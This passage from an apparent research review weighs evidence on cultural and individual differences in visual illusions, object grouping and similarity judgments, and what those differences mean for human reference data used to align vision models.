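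Researchers also can't test such different groups in exactly the same way. Himba villagers need the questions in their own language, and a poor translation could change what they think they should look for. A lack of words for shapes is a less likely explanation. Amir and Firestone cite a dictionary that includes Himba words for geometric shapes and a 2024 study in which most Himba participants named shapes such as rectangles, although researchers have often written that the Himba have no such words. Familiarity with trick pictures probably doesn't explain the result either. People in the US and UK are more likely to know that such a picture may hide a second shape, yet only about a fifth of the participants there reported one.

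It is harder to tell whether the groups differ in perception or only in attention. Someone who reports only circles may never have seen the rectangles, or may have looked at the circles and stopped there. The villagers who found rectangles when asked could see both. One woman who reported circles said she also recognized "houses" in the picture. Amir and Firestone suggest that a cultural influence on an ambiguous figure like this may be only a difference in attention. Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* adds that more research would be needed to attribute the difference to the shapes of people's buildings. To help separate perception from attention, researchers could point out the missing shapes and see whether people can then trace them.

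This distinction matters less for a human reference than for vision science, because a model is fitted only to people's answers. If one group notices panels and another notices circles, the two groups may well disagree about which other pictures the pattern resembles.

Kroupin's team reports differences on other figures too. In the Café wall illusion, staggered rows of dark and light tiles make the parallel lines between them look tilted. In curvature blindness, some wavy lines look like zigzags because of how they are shaded. The team also tested *amodal completion*, which is seeing a partly covered shape as continuing behind whatever covers it. According to *Visual illusions reveal wide range of cross-cultural differences in visual perception*, rural Namibians often failed to see what was obvious to US and UK participants, and the reverse also happened, so general difficulty with the tests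 is a poor explanation for the differences. If amodal completion does vary between societies, that variation could matter more than any misjudged line, because people rely on amodal completion to work out where one object ends and the next begins.

### The Ebbinghaus illusion

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle looks smaller when large circles surround it and larger when small ones do. *More Accurate Size Contrast Judgments in the Ebbinghaus Illusion* (de Fockert, Davidoff and colleagues, 2007) compared eight Himba adults with eight English adults. Each card had two target circles, one among large shapes and one among small shapes, and participants pointed to the target they thought was larger.

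The English participants saw a 19-millimetre circle among small shapes as equal to a 20.06-millimetre circle among large ones, an illusion of 5.6%. For the Himba, the matching size was 19.30 millimetres, an illusion of 1.6%. When the circles actually differed in size, the Himba picked the larger one 96% of the time and the English 83%.

The samples were tiny, but misunderstanding the question or answering at random can't explain the greater accuracy, whereas they could explain most other findings in this literature.

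The researchers compared two explanations. One was that the Himba concentrate on local detail, perhaps because herders have to recognize individual cattle by their markings. If so, they should pay less attention to the surrounding shapes, and the illusion should be weaker for them whatever those shapes are. The other was language. The illusion is usually weaker when the surrounding shapes differ from the target, as diamonds do from a circle. If the Himba lacked separate words for circles and diamonds and therefore saw them as more alike, switching to diamonds should weaken the illusion less for them than for English speakers.

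Diamonds weakened the illusion in both groups, and the Himba saw less of it with either shape. De Fockert's team therefore favoured attention to detail as the explanation. That seems right, but eight people per group is too few to show that diamonds weakened the illusion equally in both. The language explanation was also based on the claim about missing shape words, which now looks doubtful.

In *The ontogeny of visual context effects*, Bremner, Doherty and colleagues (2015) studied when the difference appears. They tested Himba children from two villages on a computer and compared them with British children. A few trials reversed the usual arrangement to detect children who were simply choosing the side with the bigger surrounding circles. British children showed a robust illusion from the age of 7 or 8, while Himba children showed none until 9 or 10. The gap then stayed about the same into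 adulthood.

Bremner and colleagues used the timing of the gap to test whether the groups differ in a habit of noticing context or in an ability to ignore it. The ability to filter out distractions keeps maturing into early adulthood, so if the Himba were just better at filtering, the gap should keep growing. It appeared early and then held steady, so they concluded that the groups differ in their habits of looking. Children in Opuwo, the nearest town to the villages, also showed an influence of urban life.

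The Müller-Lyer illusion develops in almost the opposite way, since it is stronger in children than in adults. In Köster's data, a child's susceptibility to the Ebbinghaus figures also barely predicted the same child's susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer. It would therefore be a mistake to treat susceptibility to illusions as one trait that a society has more or less of.

Amir and Firestone note that guppies also see the Ebbinghaus illusion, and that the statistics of natural scenes can account for it. As with the Müller-Lyer, these findings are evidence against the idea that culture creates the illusion. But the researchers who studied the Himba claim only that surroundings change its strength, so the argument mostly doesn't apply to their claim.

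### Which differences are likely to last?

The differences seem to be largest between people in cities and people in remote villages. According to Scientific American, a recent comparison of people in the US and China found no strong difference in the Ebbinghaus illusion. *When stripes in clothes deceive* reports that another illusion, in which horizontal stripes make a dress look thinner, was similar in an Eastern and a Western sample. If this pattern holds, recruiting online workers from several industrialized countries would add less variety to a human reference than the list of countries suggests.

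Researchers still disagree about why the Himba differ. Some attribute the difference to visual clutter in towns, and others to the pictures and print that come with town life. Social structure is an unlikely explanation, because theories that link close-knit societies with attention to context predict that the Himba would see a stronger Ebbinghaus illusion, but they see a weaker one. One study found that Himba villagers who had visited a town even once saw a stronger illusion than those who never had. But the number of visits made no difference, and people had gone for reasons such as their health, so something else about the visitors could explain the result. *The relationships between urbanicity, general cognitive ability, and susceptibility* (2024) explores whether general cognitive ability, rather than the look of the surroundings, accounts for the link between town life and the illusion.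 Reading seems less likely to explain differences in illusions generally, since a study in Chennai, India, reported in PsyPost's *Carefully controlled study finds visual illusions are not affected by literacy*, found no effect.

Good evidence shows that people don't need carpentered surroundings to see the Müller-Lyer illusion, but whether its strength varies between societies is unresolved. I have more confidence in the findings that Himba villagers experience a weaker Ebbinghaus illusion and tend to see circles in the Coffer pattern, although the causes of both are uncertain.

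It is unclear whether these differences change the judgments that models learn from. A gap of four percentage points in the apparent size of a circle would rarely change which of three photographs someone picks as the odd one out, but noticing different shapes in the same picture might. Recruiting judges from other societies would not necessarily fix this alone, because the photographs in training sets also come mostly from built-up places, as noted in the Coffer preprint. A vision model may therefore have learned city-dwellers' visual habits before anyone fits it to human choices.

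## Do people in different societies sort and compare things differently?

Illusions are only indirect evidence about similarity judgments, but psychologists have also compared societies on a task much like the odd-one-out task. They give people three things and ask which two go together. Most of these studies compare Americans with East Asians, and most use words instead of pictures.

### Grouping by kind or by connection

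In an early experiment, published in 1972, the psychologist L.-H. Chiu showed American and Chinese children sets of three pictures and asked them to choose two that were alike or went together. One set showed a man, a woman and a child. The Chinese children tended to choose thematic pairs, such as the woman and the child, because the mother takes care of the child. The American children tended to choose taxonomic pairs, such as the man and the woman, because both are adults.

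The children also spoke different languages, so the difference could come from language instead of culture. Ji, Zhang and Nisbett (2004), in *Is It Culture or Is It Language?*, separated the two by testing bilingual students. In the study, 43 European Americans took the test in English, and 250 Chinese students, in Beijing or at the University of Michigan, took it in either English or Chinese. Each student saw ten sets of three words, such as *monkey*, *panda* and *banana*, and picked the two most closely related. A student's score was the number of thematic pairs minus the number of taxonomic pairs, so it could run from −10 to 10.

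Although the sets offered more ways to make a thematic pair, the European Americans clearly preferred taxonomic pairs. None of the Chinese groups showed this preference. Chinese students at Michigan who took the test in English still leaned more toward thematic pairs than the European Americans there, so the language of the test can't explain the whole difference.

But language mattered for some students. Those in Beijing averaged 3.24 when tested in Chinese and 1.63 when tested in English. Mainland students at Michigan averaged 4.64 in Chinese and slightly below zero in English. The test language made no reliable difference for students from Hong Kong and Singapore, where people usually learn English in early childhood and use it often. If something in the structure of Chinese or English caused the effect, these students should have shown it too. Ji's team suggests that people who learn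 two languages together connect both to one set of associations, while people who learn the second later, at school, have partly separate sets. In a follow-up experiment, 116 students in Hong Kong and Beijing took the test in both languages about two weeks apart, and again only the mainland students' answers differed between languages.

A team that tries to broaden a human reference by recruiting people in China, but gives them English instructions, may collect judgments that look more American than those the same people would give in Chinese. The Levels dataset required fluency in English, so it would have had this problem wherever its participants lived.

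Other researchers have also found the US–China difference. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Western researchers can and should be accessing Eastern samples*, used Chinese online platforms to repeat the test with 3,535 people and report that the difference replicated. Le, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Re-examining cross-cultural similarity judgments using language statistics*, tested 119 people in the US, 149 in China and 110 in Vietnam, most of them young and well educated. Each person judged 105 triads in which a cue word, such as *cow*, had one thematic match (*grass*) and one taxonomic match (*chicken*). The Chinese participants chose the thematic match 65% of the time, the Vietnamese 60% and the Americans 56%.

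The Americans in this study also chose thematic matches more often than not, unlike those in Ji's. Which kind of grouping a society prefers apparently depends on the items, and only the gap between societies has replicated. That gap is modest. If it were nine percentage points on every triad, the Chinese and American majorities would disagree only where 41% to 50% of Americans chose the thematic match. A model trained to predict the majority answer would therefore often learn the same answer from either group, while a model trained on the proportion of people choosing each answer would learn slightly different proportions for almost every triad.

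Le's team included Vietnam to test whether the pattern extends beyond China to a country with strong historical ties to it. The Vietnamese answers didn't differ reliably from either the Chinese or the American ones. The Vietnamese results are also the least certain of the three, because 31% of the Vietnamese recruits failed the attention checks. The stricter exclusion rule the team had announced in advance would have left only 57 Vietnamese participants.

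### Could word statistics explain the gap?

Psychologists have usually concluded that Chinese and American people have different ideas of what makes things similar. Le and colleagues propose instead that people everywhere judge similarity in the same way but draw on different experiences. Someone who often hears about cows and grass together might pick the grass by the same mental process that leads someone else to pick the chicken.

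Everyday experience is hard to measure, so the team used text as a rough substitute. A program called fastText represents each word as a list of 300 numbers, which it learns from the words that tend to appear nearby. Words that people use in similar surroundings get similar lists. Le and colleagues took separate sets of lists for English, Mandarin and Vietnamese, measured the distance *d* between each cue and its two matches, and turned the distances into a prediction:

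$$p(\text{grass}) = \frac{d(\text{cow},\text{chicken})}{d(\text{cow},\text{chicken}) + d(\text{cow},\text{grass})}$$

If *cow* is 0.3 from *chicken* and 0.7 from *grass*, the formula predicts that 30% of people will choose the grass.

When the team used text in all three languages to predict each country's answers, English best predicted the American answers and Mandarin the Chinese ones, as the alternative explanation predicts. In Vietnam, however, Mandarin text had a larger estimated effect than Vietnamese text. In every country, the three languages together predicted the answers better than the local language alone.

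The word lists might predict people's choices only because they reflect each culture's preference for thematic or taxonomic matches. To test this, the team used 105 other triads in which neither option was distinctively thematic or taxonomic, such as *bird* with *lizard* or *toad*. The local word lists predicted these answers about as well. Together with differences between individual people and items, they accounted for 26% of the variance, compared with 30% on the original triads.

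This is good evidence that word statistics track similarity judgments in general, but weaker evidence that they explain the gap between countries. The team fitted separate regressions for each country, and these don't show how much of the US–China gap would remain after accounting for word statistics. The extra triads don't help much, because the team found no overall difference between countries on them. Its test checked whether some countries more often chose the option randomly labelled "Word1", so opposite disagreements on individual triads could have cancelled out. The direction of causation is also unclear, as Le and colleagues acknowledge. People who think of cows in terms of what they eat will presumably write more about cows and grass.

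### When format looks like culture

The participants in these two studies read words, while the THINGS workers looked at photographs. To test whether this matters, Carstensen and colleagues recruited 70 Americans, 44 northern Italians and 44 southern Italians through Mechanical Turk. Each person judged 84 triads, half as pictures and half as words, and the format of each triad varied randomly between people.

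Italians chose more thematic matches than Americans, and southern Italians chose more than northern Italians. The north–south difference agrees with an earlier study of Italian secondary-school students. Other researchers have linked regional differences within China to whether local farmers traditionally grew rice or wheat. Neither "the West" nor China should therefore be treated as a single population for this purpose.

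Format also seemed to matter, but only in Italy, where people chose more taxonomic matches when they read words than when they saw pictures. The estimated effect was 0.52 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds of a taxonomic choice by about 1.7, and the estimated difference between northern and southern Italy was the same size. So a researcher who showed pictures to northerners and words to southerners might find no regional difference, while one who did the reverse might find one twice its real size.

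The evidence for the format effect is borderline, since its 95% interval (−1.037 to 0.004) just included zero. The American result was inconclusive, so it doesn't show that format has no effect there. The gap between the two countries, at 0.99, was more certain and nearly twice as large as the format effect. Format can't explain that gap, because every participant saw both kinds of triad.

The Italian study is probably the most relevant of these experiments to existing human references. Its participants came from the same website as the THINGS and NIGHTS workers, and their answers still differed depending on where they lived, so it matters that neither dataset reports its workers' countries. But the gap may not be the same size in THINGS. The Italian study, like Ji's and Le's, asked which things were most closely *related*, and people may give more thematic answers to that question than when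 they are asked to pick the odd one out.

### Analytic and holistic perception

Richard Nisbett and other psychologists see the difference in grouping as part of a much broader one. They describe Western perception as *analytic*, focused mainly on separate objects and their properties, and East Asian perception as *holistic*, focused mainly on the whole scene and the relations within it. *The AHS-R*, a paper about a questionnaire that measures holistic thinking, summarizes how they trace the two styles back to ancient Greece and ancient China.

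In the classic 2001 experiment, Takahiko Masuda and Nisbett showed American and Japanese participants animated underwater scenes and asked them to describe the scenes from memory. The Japanese participants recalled more about the background and about how the fish related to it. In a recognition test, changing the background made it harder for the Japanese participants to recognize things they had already seen but had relatively little effect on the Americans.

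Later researchers have found similar differences in how people describe pictures, although they can be small. Carstensen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive diversity in context*, asked children aged 3 to 12 in the US and China to look at seven pictures and describe them from memory. The American children mentioned the main object first in 86% of their descriptions and the Chinese children in 81%. In another task, the children decided whether a machine played music because of particular blocks or because the two blocks in a pair differed. The two groups did not reliably differ in which explanation they preferred.

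Several of the same researchers had given 12 such tasks to American and Chinese adults in *US-China differences in cognition and perception across 12 tasks*. Only five of the tasks showed robust differences in the expected direction. Describing pictures from memory again showed a difference like the one between Americans and Japanese, but the task testing preference for unusual objects did not.

Simple perceptual tests have given the theory even less support. *A Preregistered Examination of Three Visual Cognition Tasks* repeated three well-known experiments with much larger samples and found little evidence of consistent differences between Americans and Asian students living in the US. People who move abroad to study may be unusual, so this result alone doesn't tell us much about people who stay in Asia. In *Investigating the geography of thought across 11 countries*, Lacko, Čeněk and colleagues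 (2024) used a preregistered design to test 993 university students from Armenia, Australia, Brazil, Bulgaria, Czechia, Germany, Ghana, the Philippines, Slovakia, Taiwan and Türkiye.

The students did three tasks based on two kinds of picture. One was a large figure made up of many small ones, such as a big letter built from copies of a different letter. People who attend to the whole should be quick to identify the large figure, and people who attend to the parts should be quick to identify the small ones. The other was a simple shape hidden in a more complicated pattern. Slow responses can come from caution or slow movement as well as slow perception, so the team used statistical models of reaction time to try to separate these causes.

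Performance varied between countries, but not in the order the theory predicts. The University of the Philippines' *Multi-site study finds no clear proof that “Western” respondents favor analytic thinking* (2026) reports that the Filipino students' results closely resembled the Slovak students'. Individualism, which is supposed to encourage analytic thinking, was associated with both styles. If the styles were opposite ends of one scale, there should be a group of people strong in one and weak in the other, but the team found no such group.

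Eye-tracking results are more mixed. Čeněk, Halámková and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-cultural analysis of eye-movement patterns in visual scene perception*, had 408 people in seven samples look freely at 70 photographs. They measured how long people looked at the main objects and how far their eyes jumped from one point to the next. The Taiwanese viewers had the most holistic pattern, as expected, but the Germans and Czechs did not differ significantly from them. The most analytic viewers were in Ghana and Türkiye, where the researchers had expected an intermediate pattern.

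By contrast, *Exploring cross-cultural variations in visual attention patterns inside and outside national borders* supports the theory. Its 242 participants viewed scenes through virtual-reality headsets, and the Taiwanese group differed from the Czech, Ghanaian and Turkish groups. Western Turks also viewed the scenes more analytically than eastern Turks. Taiwanese viewers were at the holistic end in both studies, but the findings conflict on whether Czechs are far from them.

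The material people look at may partly explain such conflicts. In *The Cross‐Cultural Interplay of Visual Attention and Artistic Design in Comics*, researchers recorded the gaze of 30 Americans and 34 Japanese as they read comics. On American comic pages that the researchers classed as objective, Americans spent 37% of their viewing time on the main object and the Japanese spent 17%. On pages classed as subjective, the figures were 29% and 34%. If the researchers had used only subjective pages, they would not have seen the expected pattern.

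These results are strong evidence against a general East–West divide in perception, but they don't refute the grouping experiments. Lacko's tasks measured how quickly people found the right answer, while the grouping tasks let people choose which relation to group by. Someone who finds a hidden shape quickly may still think that a cow belongs with grass. Čeněk's team measured where people looked, without asking them to remember, describe or compare anything, so its results don't directly contradict the fish experiment either.

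The tasks may not measure the same thing. Carstensen, Cao and colleagues cite a 2010 study that compared ten measures of social orientation and ten of cognitive style. It found little evidence that differences between cultures reflected consistent differences between individuals. The full title of *Analytic and holistic cognitive style as a set of independent manifests*, a comparison of six tests, also suggests that the tasks measure separate things. If these abilities and habits are largely independent, a failed prediction about hidden shapes is not evidence against a difference in grouping, and a difference in grouping is not evidence that people see scenes differently.

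### What 2.6 billion sketches show

Most of the studies so far used a few hundred people, many of them students. *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts* (Pera, Martino and colleagues, 2026) used 2.6 billion drawings of 344 concepts, from 236 countries and territories. The drawings came from QuickDraw, an online game in which players have 20 seconds to draw something while a neural network tries to recognize it.

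The team kept the 100 countries with the most drawings and used at most 10,000 drawings of each concept from each country, which left 223 million drawings. It then clustered them by how similar their representations were in a vision model. The median concept had two clusters. Almost everyone draws a donut the same way, but people may draw a pizza whole or as a slice, and a phone as a landline or as one of several kinds of smartphone.

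To compare countries, the researchers calculated whether each one favoured particular clusters. Suppose that 60% of one country's phone drawings show landlines, compared with 30% of those from everywhere else. The odds of a landline are then 60/40 in that country and 30/70 elsewhere, which gives an odds ratio of

$$\frac{60}{40} \times \frac{70}{30} = 3.5$$

Two countries count as similar if they have similar odds ratios across many concepts. The similar countries formed regional groups, such as South America, post-Soviet Eurasia and the English-speaking countries. The researchers didn't give the method any information about geography, so this result suggests that people's drawings differ systematically by region.

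It is less clear which concepts vary most between cultures. According to the paper's abstract, they are things people touch and handle, but the relevant analysis measured the share of a concept's drawings that fell into clear clusters instead of being too irregular to classify. Drawings of things people handle formed clearer clusters. This doesn't show that cultures disagree most about those things, because a concept can have two very clear clusters that are equally popular everywhere. The number of clusters doesn't answer the question either, because a large number could reflect variety within every country. Crows had the most clusters, at 21, followed by watermelons with nine.

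Some of the clusters also have little to do with what people think a thing is. The two main clusters for fish differ in whether the fish faces left or right. If countries differ on this, the reason might be writing direction or how people hold a pen.

The team then compared the drawings with word models like the one Le and colleagues used. For each concept, it ranked all the others by how similar the drawings were, then by how similar the words were. The two rankings barely agreed, with an average score of 0.098 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the drawing ranking, for example, the closest match to a pizza slice was a triangle, while a whole pizza came 284th. Pera and colleagues conclude that words leave out much of the variation in how people imagine things. They may be right, but the score would probably be low anyway, because one model mainly encodes shape and the other encodes how people use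 words.

The team also compared both measures with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs and values. Similarity between countries' drawings matched similarity in values 32% better than similarity between their languages did. This advantage fell to between 3% and 4% when the team used only the 25 or 50 countries with the most drawings. The comparison also favoured the drawings because the team gave each country the word lists of its main language. Australia and the US therefore had exactly the same language similarity to Italy, and only the drawings could distinguish them.

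The dataset is large but not representative. The US supplied 41.3% of the drawings, and Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand bring the total to about 54%. Mainland China, which researchers on grouping have studied more than any other non-Western country, isn't among the top 100 countries. South Africa and Kenya are the only sub-Saharan African countries in the top 100, and together they supplied 0.27% of the drawings. The limit of 10,000 drawings per concept stops Americans from dominating the clusters, but the dataset still has no drawings from people who never played.

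The dataset also leaves out drawings that the neural network did not recognize. The network learned from earlier players' drawings, so it was probably worst at recognizing unusual local forms, which a study of cultural variation needs most. It often recognized a drawing before the player had finished, which could have cut off culturally distinctive details.

### Colours, shapes and materials

In 2000, Roberson, Davies and Davidoff tested whether colour names affect which colours people judge to be alike, comparing speakers of English with speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea. Berinmo has no boundary between green and blue, but it has one between *nol* and *wor* that doesn't match any boundary between English colour names. When shown three colours and asked which two were most alike, people in each group tended to choose two that shared a name in their own language. The main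 dispute is about how arbitrary such categories are. Kay and Regier found in 2003 that the colour names of 110 unwritten languages centre on similar colours much more often than would be expected by chance. Both findings could be right, since colour names may centre on similar colours across languages even if some of their boundaries differ.

For shapes, the best-known evidence comes from studies of the Himba. In 2002, Roberson, Davidoff and Shapiro reported that the Himba did not treat perfect circles, squares and triangles as natural centres of categories, and connected this with a lack of words for such shapes. Amir and Firestone's evidence that the Himba do have such words puts that connection in doubt. Biederman, Yue and Davidoff found in 2009 that Himba participants, like American students, were more sensitive to a change from a straight edge to a curved one than to a change in how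 curved an edge was. So the Himba may well sort shapes differently while noticing much the same features.

A small recent experiment on materials used judgments closer to those on which researchers train vision models. Nagai, Watanabe and Kim (2026), in *Material perceptual space for translucent objects*, showed 64 computer-generated pictures of translucent objects to ten Australians and ten Japanese, who ranked four pictures at a time by their similarity to a fifth. English has the word *translucent* for things like wax, which light enters and scatters inside, but Japanese has no single common word for this. The two groups' judgments had broadly the same structure but differed for objects with shiny highlights. Simple features such as brightness and contrast largely predicted the Japanese judgments, while the Australian ones also depended on the objects' shapes. Ten people per country is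 too few to attribute these differences to culture or language, since a few unusual participants could have produced them.

### Which findings are most secure?

The difference between American and Chinese people in grouping words has the best support. Several teams have found it with different items and samples, and Ji's team found it even when everyone took the test in English. Its cause is still uncertain. The finding that Italians group more thematically than Americans has the next best support. It comes from one fairly small experiment, but the team had predicted it and the estimate is far from zero.

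Several comparisons of Americans with Japanese or Chinese people have found differences in how they describe scenes. This finding ranks lower because the gap can be as small as five percentage points. The colour findings are harder to rank, since the Berinmo and English results fit together well but the samples were small and the interpretation is disputed. The regional patterns in the sketches are probably real, but it isn't clear whether they reflect differences in concepts or in drawing habits. The claim about things people handle has little direct support.

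The evidence on Himba shape categories and translucent materials is weaker still and leaves those claims uncertain. The claim of a general divide between analytic Western and holistic East Asian perception is the weakest, because large tests have contradicted it.

None of these studies used the THINGS odd-one-out task with people in several countries, and it is unclear whether anyone has. The closest substitutes are the Italian experiment, which used pictures but offered only a thematic and a taxonomic answer, and the one on translucent objects, which allowed more open comparisons but had only 20 participants. The best guess is that a THINGS dataset from another country would look much like the existing one overall, with most disagreements in triplets like the cow, the chicken and the grass, where two kinds of similarity lead to different answers.

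## How much do people within one population differ?

The American and Chinese averages differ by nine percentage points, but people within each country can also differ widely. The THINGS workers often chose different items even though they did the same task with the same pictures on the same website. Some of this disagreement is carelessness, but some may reflect consistent personal habits, which a model would have to learn to match everyone.

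### Asking the same person twice

To measure agreement, the THINGS team collected roughly 25 to 40 answers per triplet for three separate sets of 1,000 triplets. For each triplet, they calculated the share of workers who made the most popular choice. These shares averaged 68.91%, 68.74% and 67.67% across the three sets. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* points out that these figures slightly overstate the agreement, because whichever answer happens to be most common in the sample counts as the consensus.

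The team also showed some workers the same triplet twice, 16 to 20 trials apart. They repeated their choice 86.34% of the time.

At the median pace, 16 to 20 trials take about a minute, so workers could easily have remembered their first answer. Their mood and understanding of the task also had little time to change. The team therefore treats 86.34% as an upper bound. Someone who saw the triplet again a week later would probably be less consistent.

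The two kinds of figure aren't directly comparable, because 68% is the share who made the most popular choice, and two people picked at random agree less often than that. If 68% of people choose one item and the rest split evenly between the other two, the chance that two people agree is

$$0.68^2 + 0.16^2 + 0.16^2 \approx 0.51$$

The true figure depends on how the disagreement is spread across the triplets, but it must be between about 51% and 68%. Workers therefore agreed with their own earlier answers far more often than with other workers' answers.

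Random clicking alone can't explain this, since a worker who clicks at random disagrees with their own answers as often as with anyone else's. Random clicking combined with memory could explain part of it, because a worker who remembers a guess and repeats it will look consistent without having any stable view of the objects.

*Modeling, Measuring, and Mapping Individual Differences in Mental Object Representations* provides better evidence for stable differences. In this study, 779 people in the US did the odd-one-out task with pictures of everyday objects. Models that allowed for individual differences predicted their choices better than models that didn't. This suggests that a person's answers to some triplets help predict their answers to others, which wouldn't be the case if people were only repeating guesses they remembered.

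On THINGS, a model that treats everyone alike can predict at most about 68% of new choices. The team's own model, which describes each object with 66 numbers for properties such as being colourful or related to animals, already predicted 64.13%. Most of the remaining improvement would have to come from knowing who is answering.

### Could the context explain it?

People's priorities also change with what they see, so some disagreements may come from the situation rather than the person. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* tested whether a model predicts choices better if it can adjust to a context picture. The researchers used the judgments in which Mechanical Turk workers saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. They turned each judgment into six triplets, each containing the two chosen pictures and one of the six rejected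 ones. The rejected picture counted as the odd one out, and the central picture as the context.

The model calculates the similarity of pictures *i* and *j* in context *c* as

$$s_{ij|c} = x_i^\top A_c\, x_j$$

Here *A<sub>c</sub>* is a grid of numbers that the model computes from the context picture. It makes some properties count more and others less, so the dimension weights can differ between contexts.

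In one example, the three pictures showed a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model without context rejected the dog, presumably because the other two are vehicles. The context picture was a deer, and both the human choice and the context-sensitive model rejected the canoe, leaving the two pictures with animals in them. On the full test set, a human-aligned version of the vision model DINOv2 matched 57.7% of the human choices. Fitting it to the new task without the context raised this to 59.8%, and using the context raised it to 68.7%. Two other human-aligned models improved by similar amounts.

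This is strong evidence that context helps to predict choices, but only indirect evidence that people would change their answer to the same triplet. Nobody judged the same triplet twice with different pictures beside it, such as a deer and then a boat. Each original judgment also came from one person, and the conversion assumes that two pictures similar to the central one are similar to each other, which the workers never said.

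If context shifts people's answers, it probably accounts for some of the disagreement in THINGS. The triplets came in random order, so two workers who judged the same cow, chicken and grass had usually seen different triplets just before. Researchers could estimate how much this matters by showing everyone in one group the same triplets in the same order, showing each person in another group those triplets in a different order, and comparing the disagreement within each group.

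### Personal similarity in judgments and in the brain

People sometimes report using a different principle from others when judging similarity. In *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013) asked 16 volunteers to arrange 96 pictures of objects on a screen so that similar things were close together. The researchers deliberately did not specify which properties to use. Afterwards, 15 volunteers said they had arranged the pictures by category, and most people said they had also used shape and colour, especially within categories. The remaining volunteer had arranged them by shape, and that arrangement resembled the output of simple computer models of image features more than it resembled anyone else's arrangement.

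The 16 volunteers match the description of the people who supplied the judgments for the 92-object laboratory set, so one sixteenth of that small human reference probably comes from someone who sorted by shape. This person presumably knew as well as the others which pictures showed animals, but found a different similarity relevant, as in the cow trial.

The volunteers still had a lot in common. Arrangements correlated significantly for 118 of the 120 possible pairs of people, and the average correlation was about 0.32. That average could be low because people had different priorities or because they placed the pictures imprecisely. These explanations are hard to tell apart because each volunteer did the task in a single session, so Mur's team couldn't compare people's arrangements with their own from another day.

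Charest, Kievit and colleagues (2014), in *Unique semantic space in the brain of each beholder predicts perceived similarity*, scanned people's brains on two separate days. According to the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *Do you see what I see* (2014), participants looked at photographs from their own lives and unfamiliar ones. For each person, the researchers recorded the pattern of brain activity for each object and calculated how different the patterns were for every pair of objects. The result was a table of distances between objects, similar to the distances between a vision model's representations.

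Each person's table was stable across the two days and differed from other people's. In the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognizing objects, the distances predicted how similar people judged the objects to be. For personally meaningful objects, the distances also predicted the part of each person's judgments that was unique to them.

The stability over two days makes a passing mood or a strategy chosen that morning an unlikely explanation. But the link to unique judgments is clearest for objects such as people's own belongings, which carry memories nobody else has. THINGS workers looked at photographs of things that weren't theirs, such as cows and chairs, so the differences between them may well be smaller.

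Later work suggests that the link also exists for finer distinctions between objects of the same kind. *Activity in perirhinal and entorhinal cortex predicts perceived visual similarities* tested whether a person's brain patterns predict their own similarity reports better than someone else's, as they should if the patterns reflect how that particular person sees the objects. The patterns did so in two regions further along in the temporal lobe.

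### Different weights or opposite ones?

The studies above show that people differ, but provide little evidence about how they differ. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, used ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters to compare three possibilities: people might share the same dimensions but weight them differently, some people might weight a dimension in the opposite direction from most others, or people might have personal reactions to particular items that no shared dimension can explain.

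In a simplified form, the models predict person *k*'s rating of item *i* as

$$r_{ki} = \sum_d w_{kd}\,f_{id} + u_{ki}$$

The number *f<sub>id</sub>* is item *i*'s position on dimension *d*, and this position is the same for everyone. The weight *w<sub>kd</sub>* is how much that dimension counts for person *k*, and *u<sub>ki</sub>* is that person's individual reaction to the item. Higashi's simplest model gives everyone the same weights and leaves out *u*. The second lets the weights vary in size but not in direction. The third also lets them change direction and people mix the dimensions in new ways, and the fourth adds *u*.

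Suppose most people give a painting two extra points for showing recognizable things. The second model allows one person to give five extra points and another half a point, but only the third and fourth models allow someone to take points off.

Higashi tested the models on people who were not in the training data. A neural network estimated each new person's profile from some of their judgments, often only 10 or 20, and the model then predicted the rest. If a model's predictions didn't improve when it allowed for another kind of difference between people, that kind was probably rare or small.

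For faces, it was enough to let people differ in their weights. In one dataset, 1,682 people arranged faces on a screen so that those with similar personalities were close together. The average of other people's arrangements correlated at 0.295 with a person's held-out arrangements, and the model with personal weights reached 0.338. Allowing reversed weights gave 0.341, a difference well within chance, and adding personal reactions gave 0.337. Simulations showed that a reversed-weight pattern as large as the differences in ordinary weights would have produced a detectable gain.

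These gains look small, but people weren't very consistent with themselves either. When Higashi split the arrangements used to estimate a person's profile in half, the halves correlated at only 0.309. The model could exceed that figure because it reduced the noise by combining a little information about the person with a lot about everyone else.

The most relevant result for human-aligned models comes from an odd-one-out task with faces. After 20 answers from a new person, the model with personal weights predicted 65.0% of that person's other choices, compared with 58.8% for a model that treated everyone alike. For face similarity, personal models also predicted people's choices better than the majority vote of about 23 others did. A noise ceiling based on majority answers therefore limits only models that give everyone the same answer.

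Two face datasets showed a small advantage for the model that allows reversals, which Higashi has no explanation for. But Higashi found almost no reversed weights in a more direct check, which estimated the weights from each rater's own answers and compared their overall direction with that of the population. Among 60 people who had each rated the attractiveness of 5,500 faces, nobody's weights pointed the opposite way. Among 2,501 people who had rated 102 faces, 1.6% did, which was too few to rule out estimation error.

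### When the average points the wrong way

Artworks gave a different result. In LAPIS, a dataset in which 553 people rated the beauty of paintings and other art, raters differed mainly in how much they preferred figurative to abstract works. Most leaned towards figurative works, but 28% leaned towards abstract ones, so an average over all the raters would show the opposite of their preference.

The weights formed a single hump, and the population's position was only 0.62 standard deviations from zero. In a bell curve, that would put about 27% of people on the other side of zero, which is almost exactly what Higashi found. So there is no natural line between the abstract-art lovers and the other raters.

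Higashi also had ratings of 2,345 of the same artworks from 129 university students in Japan and China. The students differed from one another much less. The middle columns of the table show how well each model's predictions correlated with people's ratings. The last column is stricter than the 28% above because it counts only people whose weights, across all dimensions together, pointed against the population's.

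| Raters | Same weights for everyone | Personal weights | Reversals allowed | Weights opposed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPIS | 0.432 | 0.554 | 0.575 | 9.6% |
| Students in Japan and China | 0.473 | 0.501 | 0.508 | 3.1% |

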